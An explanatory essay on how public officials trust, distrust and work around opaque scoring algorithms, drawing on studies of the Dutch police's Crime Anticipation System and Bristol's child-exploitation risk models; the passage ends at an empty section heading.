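# How officers trust, distrust and work around algorithms they cannot question

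## What it means to question an algorithm, to trust it and to answer for it

Many public authorities give their staff software that scores people or places. A police analyst may receive a map of streets where burglary is likely in the coming week, a probation officer a score for someone's risk of reoffending, and a tax auditor a list of businesses worth visiting. For *Logics and practices of transparency and opacity in real-world applications*, Veale (2017) interviewed people who worked on such systems in five countries, in areas including child protection, fire response and prisons. These systems are decision-support tools, which give a score, prediction, flag or summary to a person who formally makes the decision. Here, "officer" means any public official or other professional who receives such an output while making or preparing a decision.

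Officers often cannot find out why a tool gave the output it did. Some come to distrust the tool and go back to the underlying records. Others keep trusting a tool that is wrong. Either way, it can become hard to tell who should answer for the decision.

In a hypothetical case, a probation officer brings a file to a weekly meeting about levels of supervision. An algorithm has rated a man of 23 as high risk, and the chair asks why. The officer knows from a training leaflet that the algorithm uses convictions, age and attendance at appointments, but she does not know which of these raised the man's score or how often ratings like his have turned out right.

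She can repeat the rating, record a decision that departs from it (an override), or reread the file and replace the rating with her own assessment (substitution). Waardenburg, Huysman and Sergeeva's *In the land of the blind, the one-eyed man is king* uses "substituting" for what intelligence officers at a Dutch police station came to do with the forecasts of the Crime Anticipation System, a program that predicts where and when crimes are likely. An override leaves a trace, but substitution may leave none if she doesn't tell the meeting about it. If her own assessment then happens to match the rating, the file will look as though she had simply followed the tool.

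### Why an officer may be unable to find out

A tool is opaque when an officer cannot find out why it gave a particular output. In *How the Machine 'Thinks'* (2016), Jenna Burrell traced the opacity of algorithms to three sources.

One reason officers cannot question an algorithm is secrecy. A company may protect its product from competitors, and an authority may fear that people who know how a tool works will game it. Some of the officials who spoke to Veale feared this of their own colleagues as well as the public. Whoever holds the information can end the secrecy by releasing it.

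Another source is a lack of technical skill, because code and statistical formulas are intelligible only to people who can read them. Veale notes that prison services in the United Kingdom and the Netherlands publish the weights of models that predict reoffending. That removes secrecy, but a probation officer with no training in statistics may be no better able to answer the chair's question.

Burrell's last source of opacity is the scale and workings of machine learning itself. In her example of spam filtering, a person recognises a fraudulent email by its genre, such as the stranger with a fortune to share. A simple filter ignores word order, gives each word a weight learned from earlier messages, and adds up the weights. Someone can see every weight and still not have the kind of reason people give each other. When thousands of variables interact, even the developers may be unable to explain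 in ordinary terms why one case got a high score.

Public bodies have a fourth source of opacity that Burrell's scheme does not cover, which is that the organisation has lost the documentation or never kept it. There is nothing to read, even though nobody is hiding anything, a trained reader is available and the model may be quite simple. The staff who chose the cut-off for "high" may have left, or the supplier may have changed the software without anyone noting the date. If a tool recalculates every week and stores only the newest result, nobody can reconstruct the result an officer acted on last year. Better record-keeping helps, though mostly with future cases, but training and disclosure do not.

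These sources often occur together, and it matters which are present, because an authority cannot fix a problem of missing records by publishing its source code.

### Three things an officer may want to know

Questioning a tool means finding out which inputs drove an output, what would have changed it, and how often such outputs have been right. The chair's short question could therefore be about how the model works in general, why it gave this output, or whether outputs like this one should be believed.

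Suppose that the probation tool is a small logistic regression, a common statistical model that adds up weighted facts and converts the sum into a probability. All the numbers here are made up. The tool computes

x = −3 + 0.5 × (earlier convictions) + 0.8 × (1 if under 25, otherwise 0) + 0.4 × (missed appointments)

and then the probability of a new conviction, p = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)). It labels a person "high risk" when p is at least 0.5.

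That formula fully explains how the model works in general, but it does not explain the 23-year-old man's rating until someone adds his data. He has three earlier convictions, is under 25 and has missed two appointments, so x = −3 + 1.5 + 0.8 + 0.8 = 0.1, and p is about 0.52. The officer can then see what drove the result and what would have changed it. Without the two missed appointments, x would be −0.7 and p about 0.33, well below the cut-off. If the file shows that he was in hospital on both days, she has a good reason to depart from the rating. She could not have found that reason from the formula alone, or from the leaflet, which only listed the variables.

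She needs data on outcomes to learn how often such ratings have been right, because neither the formula nor the breakdown shows this. Suppose the tool rated 200 people as high risk three years ago, putting each at 50 per cent or more, and courts convicted 80 of them again within two years. That 40 per cent rate is a reason for caution about the tool, but it doesn't explain why this man's score is high or show whether he resembles the 80 who were reconvicted or the 120 who were not. The rate also needs careful interpretation, because close supervision may have prevented some offences and courts convict only people whom the police catch.

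The example makes real tools look more transparent than they are, because with only four terms the contribution of each fact is plain. In a large model of the kind Burrell had in mind, the "main reasons" shown to an officer are often an approximation from a second calculation. The officer may therefore get an answer about the individual case without being able to check that it is correct.

### Trust, reliance and the ways they go wrong

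An officer may repeat a rating without believing it. In *Trust in Automation*, a review of research on how people work with automated systems, Lee and See (2004) treat trust as an attitude and reliance as a behaviour. They define trust as the attitude that an agent, human or automated, will help a person reach their goals when the situation is uncertain and the person is vulnerable. They draw on social psychology to explain how trust can lead to reliance. Beliefs about the tool shape the attitude, the attitude shapes an intention, and the intention leads to behaviour if circumstances allow.

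Other researchers define trust as the intention itself, a willingness to make oneself vulnerable to another party. *Trust Us*, a paper that compares the two most cited definitions, connects them through risk: a person forms the intention by weighing the attitude against the perceived risk. On that account, two officers could think equally well of a tool but differ in their willingness to act on it because one is deciding on a patrol route and the other on whether to take a child from its parents.

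Reliance is acting on a tool's output. An officer can rely on a tool without trusting it, because a manager requires it, because forty files are waiting, or because only overrides require a form. Lee and See also mention the reverse, operators who trust a system and mean to use it but lack the time to engage it. A high rate of agreement with a tool is therefore weak evidence that officers trust it.

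Lee and See take two terms for inappropriate reliance from Raja Parasuraman and Victor Riley (1997). Misuse is relying on a tool that does not merit it, as when the crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* followed a faulty navigation system off course for 24 hours, until the ship ran aground. Disuse is rejecting a capable tool, as when operators in paper mills refused automated controllers. Lee and See attribute such failures partly to a mismatch between trust and what the system can do, which they describe in terms of calibration, resolution and specificity. Calibration is how well trust matches the system's capability. Resolution is how far trust changes when capability changes; an officer who feels much the same about a good tool and a poor one has low resolution. Specificity is whether trust attaches to particular functions, so that an officer might trust a tool's forecasts of burglary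 but distrust its forecasts of nuisance.

Appropriate reliance means following a tool when it is right and departing from it when it is wrong. This requires more than well-calibrated trust. An officer who knows that a tool is right in eight cases out of ten, and always follows it, will be wrong in the other two. To do better, she must recognize which cases the tool gets wrong. For that she needs some understanding of the individual case, either from an explanation of the output or from evidence that the tool did not use.

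*Automation bias* is the tendency to follow a tool's output despite contrary evidence, or to stop looking for such evidence. The term comes from research in the 1990s on aviation and other automated work, in which Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka (1996) described people who let automated cues replace a careful search for information. *Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) separates errors of omission from errors of commission. A caseworker makes an error of omission by overlooking a child in danger because no flag appeared, and an error of commission by opening an investigation because of a flag that the file contradicts. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) keeps the central element in its definition for present-day AI systems, that people favour the system's output even when other information contradicts it.

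*Algorithm aversion* is the tendency to reject an algorithm's advice even when it is more accurate than the available human judgment. Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey introduced the term in *Algorithm Aversion* (2015) for the loss of confidence after a person sees an algorithm make a mistake, but later writers have applied it to most kinds of reluctance. The condition about accuracy is easy to forget, but it means that an officer who refuses a bad tool is not averse in this sense. The term is also a poor fit for the distrust felt by the people the tools are used on. *Humble Machines* (Knowles, Richards and colleagues, 2022) traces that distrust to a well-founded fear of being wrongly marked as untrustworthy, and treats it as separate from decision-makers' own distrust.

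*Selective adherence* means following a tool's advice mainly when it agrees with what the officer already believes. Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc (2022) brought the term into research on public administration. They were particularly concerned about officials who accept advice when it fits a stereotype about the person being assessed. Selective adherence is hard to detect from the total number of overrides. An officer who overrides a fifth of all ratings may appear to use independent judgment, yet still accept the rest because they match her prejudices.

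Applying the label "algorithm aversion" takes more outside knowledge than applying any of the others, because the observer must know how accurate both the tool and the human judgment are. Seeing an officer reject a score isn't enough to tell whether the rejection was a mistake or good work.

### What accountability requires

In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, Mark Bovens (2007) defines accountability as a social relation whose core is "the obligation to explain and justify conduct". This is narrower than its use in everyday political speech, where it can mean almost anything good about government. An actor, either an individual official or an organisation, has a formal or informal obligation to explain and justify their conduct to a forum, which may be a superior, a court, a parliament, an audit office or a journalist. The forum can ask questions and pass judgment, and the actor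 may face consequences.

Bovens insists on the possibility of consequences, since without it an account is only information that someone chose to provide. The consequences can be informal, such as a damaged career or having to explain oneself in front of television cameras. The forum can also leave them to others, as when an audit office exposes waste and parliament puts pressure on the minister.

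The probation meeting fits this definition fairly well. The officer is the actor, and the chair speaks for a forum that can question her, judge her answer and think less of her next time. However, she lacks the means to explain the rating. She can justify having followed the procedure, but for the content of the rating she can only point to the tool, which is software and therefore neither an official nor an organisation. The authority that bought the tool and its supplier are organisations, but neither answers questions at the meeting.

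Bovens argues that transparency is not enough for accountability, because it does not necessarily involve scrutiny by a specific forum. An authority can publish a model's weights without having to defend them to anyone. Accountability in his sense also concerns past conduct. *An Interactionist View of Accountability* quotes the political scientist Johan Olsen, for whom accountability includes "establishing facts and assigning causality and responsibility". A forum that meets a year later can do this only if someone recorded the tool's output and what the officer did with it, and it lacks that record when documentation is missing or substitution is silent.

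### What kinds of evidence can answer which questions

Researchers have to observe officers in person to learn what they do with a tool over months or years, including things that no form records. Waardenburg and her colleagues report 31 months of fieldwork at the Dutch police, with 565 hours of observing intelligence officers at work and 33 formal interviews. In such a study, researchers can follow a change of practice from its beginning and notice a substitution that does not appear in the paperwork. But the study covers few places, so they cannot use it to estimate how common the practice is elsewhere.

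Interviews cover more organisations and bring out people's reasons, though as they themselves describe them. Veale interviewed 27 people. He found them however he could, because no public body appeared to keep a reliable register of projects, and he took notes instead of recording because the subject was sensitive. He does not claim they are representative. He also points out that most of their worries about gaming were about what might happen and did not come from experience with a working system.

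Case records can show, over thousands of decisions, how often officers depart from a score and in which kinds of case. They seldom show why, and they cannot distinguish an officer who followed a score from one who reached the same view independently. Experiments can help with this because researchers can give advice to some participants and not others, on cases where the right answer is already known, and measure what the advice changed. But the setting is artificial, and the participants are often people who are not officers and will never have to explain the decision to anyone.

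Official inspections and inquiries examine what happened in a particular organisation, and some inspectors can demand documents that no researcher would see. They usually begin after something has gone wrong, so their cases are a poor guide to how often tools fail. Statutes and court judgments determine what an officer must do and who may challenge the result, but they don't show what officers do in practice. Evidence can show what choices an officer had, but it cannot settle whether it is fair to hold her responsible for an output she had no means of questioning.

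## How Dutch police intelligence officers came to replace a crime prediction system

Between October 2016 and April 2019, Lauren Waardenburg followed intelligence officers at a Dutch police station whose job was to pass on the forecasts of a crime prediction system. By the end, the officers had stopped basing their advice on the forecasts, and the managers who acted on that advice did not know this. She published the study with her colleagues Huysman and Sergeeva as *In the land of the blind, the one-eyed man is king*. Her doctoral thesis, *Behind the scenes of artificial intelligence* (2021), gives a longer account.

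The intelligence department had about 15 full-time staff. In the second year, Waardenburg spent around three days a week there, usually at the desk next to an officer's, and wrote down which features of the system the officers used and how they reasoned about its predictions. She sat in on 47 management meetings and 123 briefings, and interviewed eight intelligence officers, seven data scientists, 13 police managers and five patrol officers. She also did some of the intelligence work herself and eventually showed new officers how to use the system, so she was partly a member of the group she was describing.

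### The system and the people around it

The Crime Anticipation System, or CAS, was inspired by PredPol, an American program. The national police leadership chose to build its own version rather than buy PredPol, to avoid sharing sensitive data with outsiders and to control what went into the model. It hired three data scientists in 2012, and they finished a first version in 2013. To prevent profiling, the police left out data about individuals.

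The data scientists divided the Netherlands into squares of 125 by 125 metres. They sampled three years of each square's history at two-week intervals, which gave 76 rows of data per square. Each row held 47 predictors. Of these, 28 described crime, such as the number of burglaries in the last two weeks and the time since the last one, and 19 described the population, such as the number of addresses, the average house price and the number of one-parent households. Each row also recorded whether the crime being predicted happened in the following two weeks.

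A logistic regression, the same kind of model as in the invented probation example, learned a weight for each predictor from these rows and then produced a probability for every square. Thresholds determined which squares appeared on the map and in what colour, with darker colours for higher probabilities. Every week the software collected new data, refitted the model and drew new maps. Users could select a location, a type of crime and a time block, but the map did not show why a square had its colour.

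CAS was meant to help police managers decide where to send patrols and specialised teams. The managers hardly looked at it, and one of them told an intelligence officer, "You lost me at http." The data scientists worked in another building and rarely spoke to the managers, which left the intelligence officers between the two groups. Until then, the officers had mostly searched databases at colleagues' request, a low-status back-office job that required no special knowledge of technology or police work.

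When the police tested CAS in five large cities in 2015, intelligence officers were already producing the forecasts for local managers. Waardenburg recounts that the officers' importance surprised the evaluators from the Police Academy, who then proposed a larger role for them. The evaluators wanted the officers to update predictions after local changes, such as the arrest of a burglar, and to add information, such as the methods that burglars in the area used most. They also wanted the officers to look for causes that could explain why a crime was likely in a particular place. The data scientists agreed, but did not think the officers needed to understand the model to do this. One data scientist said that intelligence officers didn't have to deal with "any kind of technical stuff" because "they just get the maps".

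### Copying out every prediction

At first the intelligence officers were what the researchers call messengers. The managers had asked for a weekly overview, which was tedious to produce. A week has 42 blocks of four hours, and CAS covered four types of crime, so an officer had to make 168 selections in a drop-down menu. Whenever a coloured square appeared, she typed the crime, day, time and neighbourhood into a Word document. The document listed about 28 timeframes and 56 locations.

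The officers could not tell which of these predictions mattered. They were afraid of leaving out one that later came true, so they reported them all. One officer, Eva (all names are pseudonyms), assumed that "all police managers probably know what's behind the predictions", but the managers did not know. They found the lists too long and complained that they gave no causes. Rudy, a police manager, said he and his colleagues were quick to ignore predictions that were too broad.

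On paper, the officers followed the system completely in this period, but they had no opinion of its predictions that could have given them a reason to depart from one. Their compliance had little effect on where patrols went, because the managers mostly ignored the lists.

### Asking why a square turned red

In response to the complaints, the officers took on the role that the researchers call interpreter. They wanted to know what each prediction was based on and asked the data scientists for a tool that would show them. Maya, an intelligence officer, said that CAS contained many variables but only a few of them led to a given prediction, and she wanted to know which. Her colleague Wendy said, "Even if it's only a top three, that's already something."

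Fred asked because his advice depended on why a square had turned red. If the cause was many recent crimes, he could suggest that patrols drive around there. If it was demographic data that pointed to wealthy residents, he thought the police should warn the residents and get them to improve their locks.

The head of the data science team answered that the algorithm did not easily show why it made a prediction. The team believed that finding patterns in so much data took mathematics that "probably extends beyond human reasoning". It sent the officers a link to the list of variables and told them which police database the data came from. But the list was the same for every square in the country, so Fred couldn't use it to answer his question about any one of them.

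The officers then turned to the police records, which they could search themselves. They noticed that CAS often predicted burglaries in the morning. People who come home from work to a broken window usually can't say when the burglar came, so the police report gives a period, such as 08:00 to 18:00. The officers inferred that CAS took the start of this period as the time of the burglary.

Counting burglaries by the start of their reported periods can shift the predicted peak, as an invented example shows. Suppose an area had three burglaries, with reported periods of 08:00 to 18:00, 08:00 to 17:00 and 13:00 to 15:00. Counting start times puts two of the three in the block from 08:00 to 12:00. Spreading each burglary evenly over its reported period instead gives that block about 0.8 of a burglary and the block from 12:00 to 16:00 about 1.8. The predicted peak moves from the morning to the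 afternoon, although the records are the same. The example cannot show that spreading is more accurate, because nobody knows when the burglaries happened, but it does show that the officers had found a real question about the design.

When they suggested another way of calculating the times, the data scientists replied that theirs was the "only scientifically proven method". An officer also emailed to say that CAS was predicting car burglaries in places where cars were not allowed, and Dennis, the lead developer, answered that "it really was a parking area". The thesis does not establish who was right. The officer's objection was reasonable but not decisive, because a car-free street may have a garage beneath it. The officers came away thinking that local knowledge would not change the model, and Wendy concluded that data scientists "don't have a clue about police work".

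Their contact with the police on the street went better. They printed out predictions and sat down with patrol officers to ask what kinds of houses and locks there were and how good the street lighting was. They learned from managers that advice had to be short, so they cut the weekly list to five timeframes and two locations. They also added details such as "mainly student houses" or a nearby rehabilitation centre for former prisoners. They often could not tell whether these details had anything to do with the score, and managers who read the advice could not tell which parts came from the model and which from the intelligence officers.

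They also deleted predictions that they thought made no sense. One of their rules was to drop a burglary prediction if there had been no burglaries the week before. This removes the predictions that add most to what the police already know. A model with 47 predictors is worth having only if it sometimes picks out a place that last week's crime reports do not. The officers had already replaced some of the model's predictions with a simpler rule of their own, while still giving the advice under the system's name.

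### Building an alternative that they could explain

The managers were pleased with the shorter advice and set aside about 20 minutes at the start of their regular meetings for the intelligence officers to present it. But the officers still could not explain the predictions. When they discussed this with Rick, the head of their department, he told them to use their own expertise, since human intelligence was "by definition smarter than algorithmic systems". Joey, one of the officers, said he trusted CAS less than the information he could gather from the police databases. He distrusted its predictions of nuisance most.

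The officers asked the local IT desk for a tool that ran on Excel. It let them store police reports, label them, search them for patterns and see how it reached every figure. Louisa spent a Sunday reading and labelling reports of car burglaries until she saw a connection between them. For crime times, the tool used a weighted average of the periods in past reports, which was how the officers dealt with the problem of the start times. The officers made the predictions themselves by looking at past patterns, as the tool did not forecast anything.

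The researchers call this last role "curator". Wendy said that the officers now turned to CAS at the end, when they already saw a problem. They checked it against CAS and noted that "it supports our judgment". This is close to selective adherence, since nothing in her description suggests that they would have changed their advice if CAS had disagreed. Eventually the officers stopped mentioning CAS.

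The officers did not tell the managers about these choices. Rick said at a department meeting, "We should keep these choices away from police management", arguing that managers needed a clear recommendation, not an account of the tools behind it. The officers had reason to think nobody would ask. When they explained their slides at management meetings, the managers looked at their phones and followed the advice anyway. By the end, the presentation was a single slide. On one such slide, the officers advised alcohol and drug tests for road users on weekend nights because of incidents of disorderly conduct, without giving a source.

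The managers carried on as though the predictions still came from the system. In an email they explained that they were sending a specialised team to an area for two weeks based on the "home and car burglary predictions". One manager, Harry, assumed that people who knew CAS had thought the recommendations through. The data scientists did not know about the substitution either, and believed that the intelligence officers were making the predictions useful to the police. But the officers' own head of department had encouraged the substitution, which matters in deciding who should answer for it.

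The officers did this partly out of distrust, but the change also suited them. They had been a back office that waited for requests, and now, in Wendy's words, they had "a seat at the table". The managers' wish for brevity also contributed, because an account of where the advice came from was the easiest part to cut.

### Could anyone have explained a square?

*In the land of the blind* attributes the outcome to the opacity of learning algorithms and refers to an "impassable knowledge boundary" between the officers and machine learning. But CAS was a logistic regression, a kind of model in which it is easy to calculate what each predictor added to a score.

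In this example, two squares have the same predicted probability of burglary. Only the predictors come from CAS, and all the numbers are invented. The model starts from an intercept of −5.0, which represents a square that is average in every respect. For each predictor, it then adds the predictor's weight multiplied by how far the square differs from the average.

| Predictor | Contribution in square A | Contribution in square B |
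|---|---|---|
| Burglaries in the last two weeks | 1.5 | 0.0 |
| Time since the last burglary | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Number of addresses | 0.2 | 1.1 |
| Average house price | 0.1 | 1.0 |
| One-parent households | 0.0 | 0.4 |
| The other 42 predictors together | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| **Sum** | **2.8** | **2.8** |

For both squares x = −5.0 + 2.8 = −2.2, and the probability is 1 / (1 + e^2.2), or about 0.10, compared with about 0.007 for an average square. The map shows A and B in the same colour, although nearly all of A's score comes from recent burglaries and nearly all of B's from the type of neighbourhood. By Fred's reasoning, A needs car patrols, while residents of B need warnings about their locks. Under their rule about the previous week, the officers would have kept A on the list if one of its recent burglaries fell in that week, and deleted B.

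The data scientists could have produced such a table, because they had the weights and the data, and the calculation takes 47 multiplications per square. The size of the dataset was not an obstacle, since the rows of history are needed to estimate the weights but not to break down a score afterward. The map could have shown Wendy's top three next to each square.

Such a table would still have had limits. Many predictors overlap. For example, a square with several burglaries in the last two weeks has also had one recently. A regression that is refitted every week can shift weight between overlapping predictors while the scores barely change, so the top three might have changed from week to week for reasons that meant nothing to the police. The totals for crime history and for population, which were what Fred wanted, would usually have been steadier. The table also could not have shown what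 causes burglary. House prices may help to predict burglary in square B without being what draws burglars there. The evaluators had asked the intelligence officers for causes, and the Excel tool could not have supplied them either.

Answering the question about crime times required even less mathematics. If the officers' inference was correct, one line of documentation saying that CAS used the start of the reported period would have been enough.

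For the questions the officers asked, most of the opacity came from how the police organised the work. Nobody gave the officers the contributions, and the people who could have calculated them thought officers had no use for them. Waardenburg describes CAS as a relatively basic and simple learning algorithm, but says the size of the data and the number of predictions made it opaque in practice, even to its developers. The case suggests that police forces need to pass on what their present models can already show, but it is only weak evidence that they need simpler models.

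It is harder to say whether the officers would have kept using CAS if they had seen the contributions. They would still have found its times implausible and had access to more data than the model used. They might even have rejected more predictions, because a score is easier to dismiss when one can see that it is based on house prices.

In April 2021, two years after the fieldwork ended, the chief of police decided to publish the pseudocode and variables of CAS in response to a freedom of information request. The decision appears in ministerial answers that the Tweede Kamer, the lower house of the Dutch parliament, published in its 2021–2022 session. According to the same answers, students and doctoral researchers had carried out more than ten studies of CAS in four years. Pseudocode outlines a program in readable form, so outsiders can use it to examine the general method, but an intelligence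 officer looking at a red square would have learned little more from it than from the list of variables.

### How suspects' names came back

The police had kept information about individuals out of the model to prevent profiling, but the intelligence officers added suspects to their advice. Managers had told the officers that predictions would mean more if they "dared to add suspects". When CAS predicted the same crime in the same place for weeks, Joey looked for a suspect who was repeatedly active there and added the person's name, photograph and sometimes usual method.

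This was in line with the developers' wishes. Dennis had wanted the officers to enrich a burglary prediction with "who could do it", and his example of useful information was people the police should look out for. The safeguard therefore applied only to the model, and nobody seems to have extended it to the work that the same force had designed to follow the model.

The researchers saw one result of this in June 2018. CAS had predicted a high level of nuisance, and Louisa had searched the databases for a suspect who might fit and put him on the slide for the briefing. Some of the patrol officers objected because they knew the man as a more serious criminal and found it ridiculous to watch him for nuisance. The commander ended the discussion without addressing what they knew about him, saying that the information came from the intelligence department, so there would be a reasonable link. Nobody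 questioned it further.

Years later the justice minister, van Weel (2026), in *Antwoorden Kamervragen over het artikel ‘Politie stapte in stilte af van algoritme*, assured parliament that CAS results showed how likely a type of crime was in an area and never pointed to a person or a population group. This describes the map fairly, but patrol officers at this station could see a face next to a square. Van Weel added that the police could not check an individual on a risk score alone, and that any action needed additional, current information and human judgment. At this station, that additional information could be about a suspect whom an intelligence officer had looked up because of the score. The study does not report whether officers stopped anyone for that reason.

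The model's inputs included the distance to the nearest known burglar and the number of suspects living in an area, according to the researchers' 2018 description. Both figures come from records about particular people, though neither identifies anyone on the map, so the phrase "no individual data" may make the inputs sound more impersonal than they were.

### Why trust in CAS grew while its use declined

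In 2018, 23 months into the fieldwork, the researchers' account had focused mainly on the patrol officers who received the advice, and on how the intelligence officers selected from CAS's predictions and added to them. In one case, Louisa and her colleague Ben chose two new hotspots over two familiar ones because they thought patrols would get bored with the same places. The patrol officers did not see this work. They believed that CAS was too complex for them to question and came to regard it as more objective than their own local knowledge. The researchers found it paradoxical that so much human judgment had strengthened the patrol officers' belief in the algorithm.

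The later study covers managers instead of patrol officers. It also describes how intelligence officers replaced CAS, which the 2018 account does not mention. The two accounts fit together well. Human editing made the advice shorter and more relevant, but its recipients credited CAS. After that, the intelligence officers could remove CAS from the process without anyone noticing a difference.

During the interpreter period, burglaries at the station fell 47 per cent from the year before, the largest reduction in the country, and the station won a national award called Harm Alarm. Internally, the managers wrongly gave most of the credit to the learning algorithm.

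The fall in burglaries may have been due to the model, the intelligence officers' editing of its predictions, or neither. Waardenburg suggests that burglary may have become less attractive as criminals moved to cybercrime. A station that wins a prize for the largest fall also tends to have had an unusually bad year before, and would probably have improved anyway. Even if better deployment of patrols did prevent burglaries, the managers had been following a list that the officers had cut from 56 locations to two and supplemented with their own research.

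### Whether the officers' own advice was better

The study does not show whether the officers sensibly dropped a poor tool or showed algorithm aversion when they replaced CAS. They compared the crime times from their Excel tool with those from CAS and preferred their own because these were "more explainable". Neither the officers nor the researchers tested the times or the recommendations against later crimes, and the study doesn't report how accurate CAS was at this station.

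In principle, someone could have tested whether CAS or the officers predicted burglaries better. Each week, they could have taken the squares that CAS coloured, the places that the officers recommended and a list of places burgled in the past month, then counted how many of the next week's burglaries fell inside each selection, with the total area held equal. The list is important because both CAS and the officers relied heavily on past crime and might have done no better than it. Patrols complicate the comparison, since a correct prediction can look wrong if the police go there and deter the burglar. Some of the officers' advice, such as a recommendation for alcohol tests on weekend nights, was also too vague to score because it included no prediction of where or when a particular crime would occur.

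It is also unclear how common it was for officers to replace predictions. The detailed observation comes from one department, in a police force where managers, analysts and developers had little contact. But Waardenburg also attended 14 regional and national gatherings of intelligence officers, and towards the end of her fieldwork the officers there agreed that they needed to replace predictions. The idea had therefore spread beyond one station, but this doesn't show what officers elsewhere did, because people at a meeting may describe what they would like to do.

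An example from Utrecht suggests that CAS and other records could be used side by side. Website voor de politie's *3 misverstanden over predictive policing*, an article for a police readership, describes the city centre in the spring of 2018, when nearly all the related types of crime were falling but thieves were still breaking into cars, especially in parking garages. Both the ordinary crime figures and CAS showed the problem, so it is hard to see what CAS added. The article says that the police team, not the system, decides where officers go. Because it was written to correct misunderstandings about predictive policing, it is more likely to present an orderly case than a messy one.

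### The end of the system

*Predictive policing* (Mali, Bronkhorst-Giesen and den Hengst, 2017), the Police Academy's evaluation of the national pilot, was published in February 2017. It concluded that the result of a prediction, however good, depends on what people do with it, and listed management, culture, professional discretion and leadership among the influences. Waardenburg's fieldwork supports this conclusion and also shows how it makes evaluation harder. An evaluator comparing stations with and without CAS in 2019 would have counted this station as a user, although its advice no longer came from the system.

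The police used CAS nationally from 2017 until the middle of December 2025, ANP's *Politie gestopt met algoritme dat criminaliteit voorspelde* reports. They said its operational value was unclear because it had never had unambiguous goals or measurable criteria for success. The national audit office had already found in 2022 that CAS fell short of basic requirements. In response, the police promised better documentation and began to block certain data on arrival instead of removing them later, according to further ministerial answers published by the Tweede Kamer. They also stopped using demographic data after 2022, so a score like square B's could no longer have come from house prices or household types.

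In his answers of March 2026, van Weel said CAS had made a positive contribution in several teams, but conceded that its exact operational value was unclear. A review under the police's new rules for algorithms had concluded that repairing its shortcomings would take more effort than it was worth. He did not say how the police had established the positive contribution. Managers at the station Waardenburg studied would presumably have credited CAS with one, though they would have been describing the work of their intelligence officers.

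When the police stopped using CAS after eight years of national use, they still had other applications that show which incidents took place in an area during a given period, according to a minister's answers to the Tweede Kamer in its 2022–2023 session. The intelligence officers had built their alternative to CAS from similar records. ANP reports that the police have archived the system's code, data and documentation for five years and will then destroy them. Until then, someone could still measure how well CAS predicted crime. To find out whether the officers did better, they would also need the slides and spreadsheets from the stations, which the minister did not mention in those answers.

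## What interviews and observation show in other agencies and in hospitals

The Dutch intelligence officers lost confidence in CAS when the data scientists could not tell them why a square was red. Staff in other agencies had unanswered questions too, but they often distrusted their tools for other reasons. Social workers in Bristol, England, doubted a list of children at risk because it left out girls they knew to be victims. Child-welfare workers in the American Midwest understood one of their tools well enough to manipulate it, and resented it because it made decisions they considered theirs to make.

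### Known victims missing from the list

In 2015, staff from Bristol City Council and Avon and Somerset Police moved into a police station together to pool what public bodies knew about the city's families. Their team, Insight Bristol, built the Think Family Database from social care, school, housing, benefits, health and police records. The database covers about 55,000 families, according to Bristol City Council's *Insight Bristol*. Wilding and Burgess's *Police built a sprawling crime-prediction machine. Some results couldn’t be trusted*, from a 2026 investigation by Liberty Investigates and WIRED, gives a figure of close to half a million people.

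A police data scientist then led work on models that gave children a risk score. The model for sexual exploitation looked for children who resembled about 1,000 known victims, using anonymised data from the charity Barnardo's. Persistent absence from school or concerns about mental health raised a child's score, and the model also analysed links to other people whom the agencies regarded as victims or likely perpetrators. A later model, for criminal exploitation, also used rent arrears, housing support and free school meals. Social workers used the scores to decide which children to help first, and police used them to look for potential offenders, according to *Bristol data tools risked wrongly flagging victims and suspects* (2026), a report in the local newspaper The Bristol Cable from the same investigation.

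The scores seem to have surprised nobody at first. Gary Davies, the former police chief superintendent who led Insight Bristol, recalls that social workers already knew most of the children with the highest scores.

Then the police stopped using the council's data. They wanted to score children across their whole area, which covers five councils, but could not reach data-sharing agreements with the others. That left the model with only police records, which include victims and perpetrators of crime but lack most of the social information it had used before. A girl who often missed school and had mental health problems, but had never come to the attention of the police, could have scored high before the change but would barely have registered afterwards.

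This explanation comes from a 2023 review by Social Finance, a non-profit, for Bristol and neighbouring Somerset, which was planning a similar system. Staff told the reviewers that children who should have been on the lists were missing. "We know there's young girls that get criminally exploited, but they don't come up," one said, adding that staff therefore did not talk about them.

Another staff member complained by email that people who had been victims of sexual offences in the past month scored below burglars. The low scores for recent victims are harder to justify than the high scores for burglars, because a young burglar may also be a victim. Exploiters often coerce their victims into theft, according to an account of the Bristol project held by the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing.

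One worker used to go through a list of 30 names, emailing people and checking the details, but more or less gave up because it took so long. At an invented figure of 20 minutes a name, the list would take ten hours. Even with more time, a social worker reading the 30 files could find out which children did not belong on the list, but not which children were missing from it. The staff noticed the girls who were missing from the list because they already knew them. Distrust of the list could keep staff from acting on a baseless score, but it did little to protect a child whom the model had not listed and the staff had not noticed.

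Bristol staff could ignore the risk score and still look up a child's school absences or a recent incident at home in the database, so unlike the Dutch officers, they did not need to build their own tool. The reviewers found that the database was useful and could lead to "timelier responses", but called the risk scores its "weakest element". The council later dropped both exploitation models and kept the database.

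### Models that nobody could reconstruct

The staff also distrusted the scores because they could not find out where the numbers came from. One said this made them uncomfortable letting the scores guide their work, and another would not cite the database in a meeting.

Probably nobody could have given them a proper answer. The Social Finance reviewers had to abandon their plan to test the models because nobody could find the source code or the list of variables. Rob Procter, a professor at the University of Warwick who advised the reviewers, told Wilding and Burgess that the documentation of how the models were built was nowhere near sufficient. Elle Pearson, a doctoral researcher, interviewed more than a dozen staff of the police and local councils. When she started, nobody could tell her what data they had, where it came from or which system used it.

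The division of work between the two organisations made this worse. Avon and Somerset Police say on their website that the council shares data with them and that they have built exploitation models for the council in return. The force offers users training based on how much they use a model, and information on how the model works if the whole force uses it. As worded, that commitment does not cover the council's social workers, who were at least one organisation away from the people who chose the variables.

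The council shut down the exploitation models in May 2023, according to a freedom of information disclosure reported in The Bristol Cable's *Surveillance isn’t safeguarding* (2026). Wilding and Burgess say only that the models were no longer in use by June. The council had judged them "not fit for operational use". The Bristol Cable reports that the council reached this conclusion after the independent review, while Wilding and Burgess say the review and the use of the models ended at around the same time. Responses to records requests suggest that neither the council nor the police kept any record of the decision. The council's web page about Insight Bristol reports the favourable findings of the Social Finance review but does not mention the exploitation models.

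### Whether the Bristol scores influenced decisions

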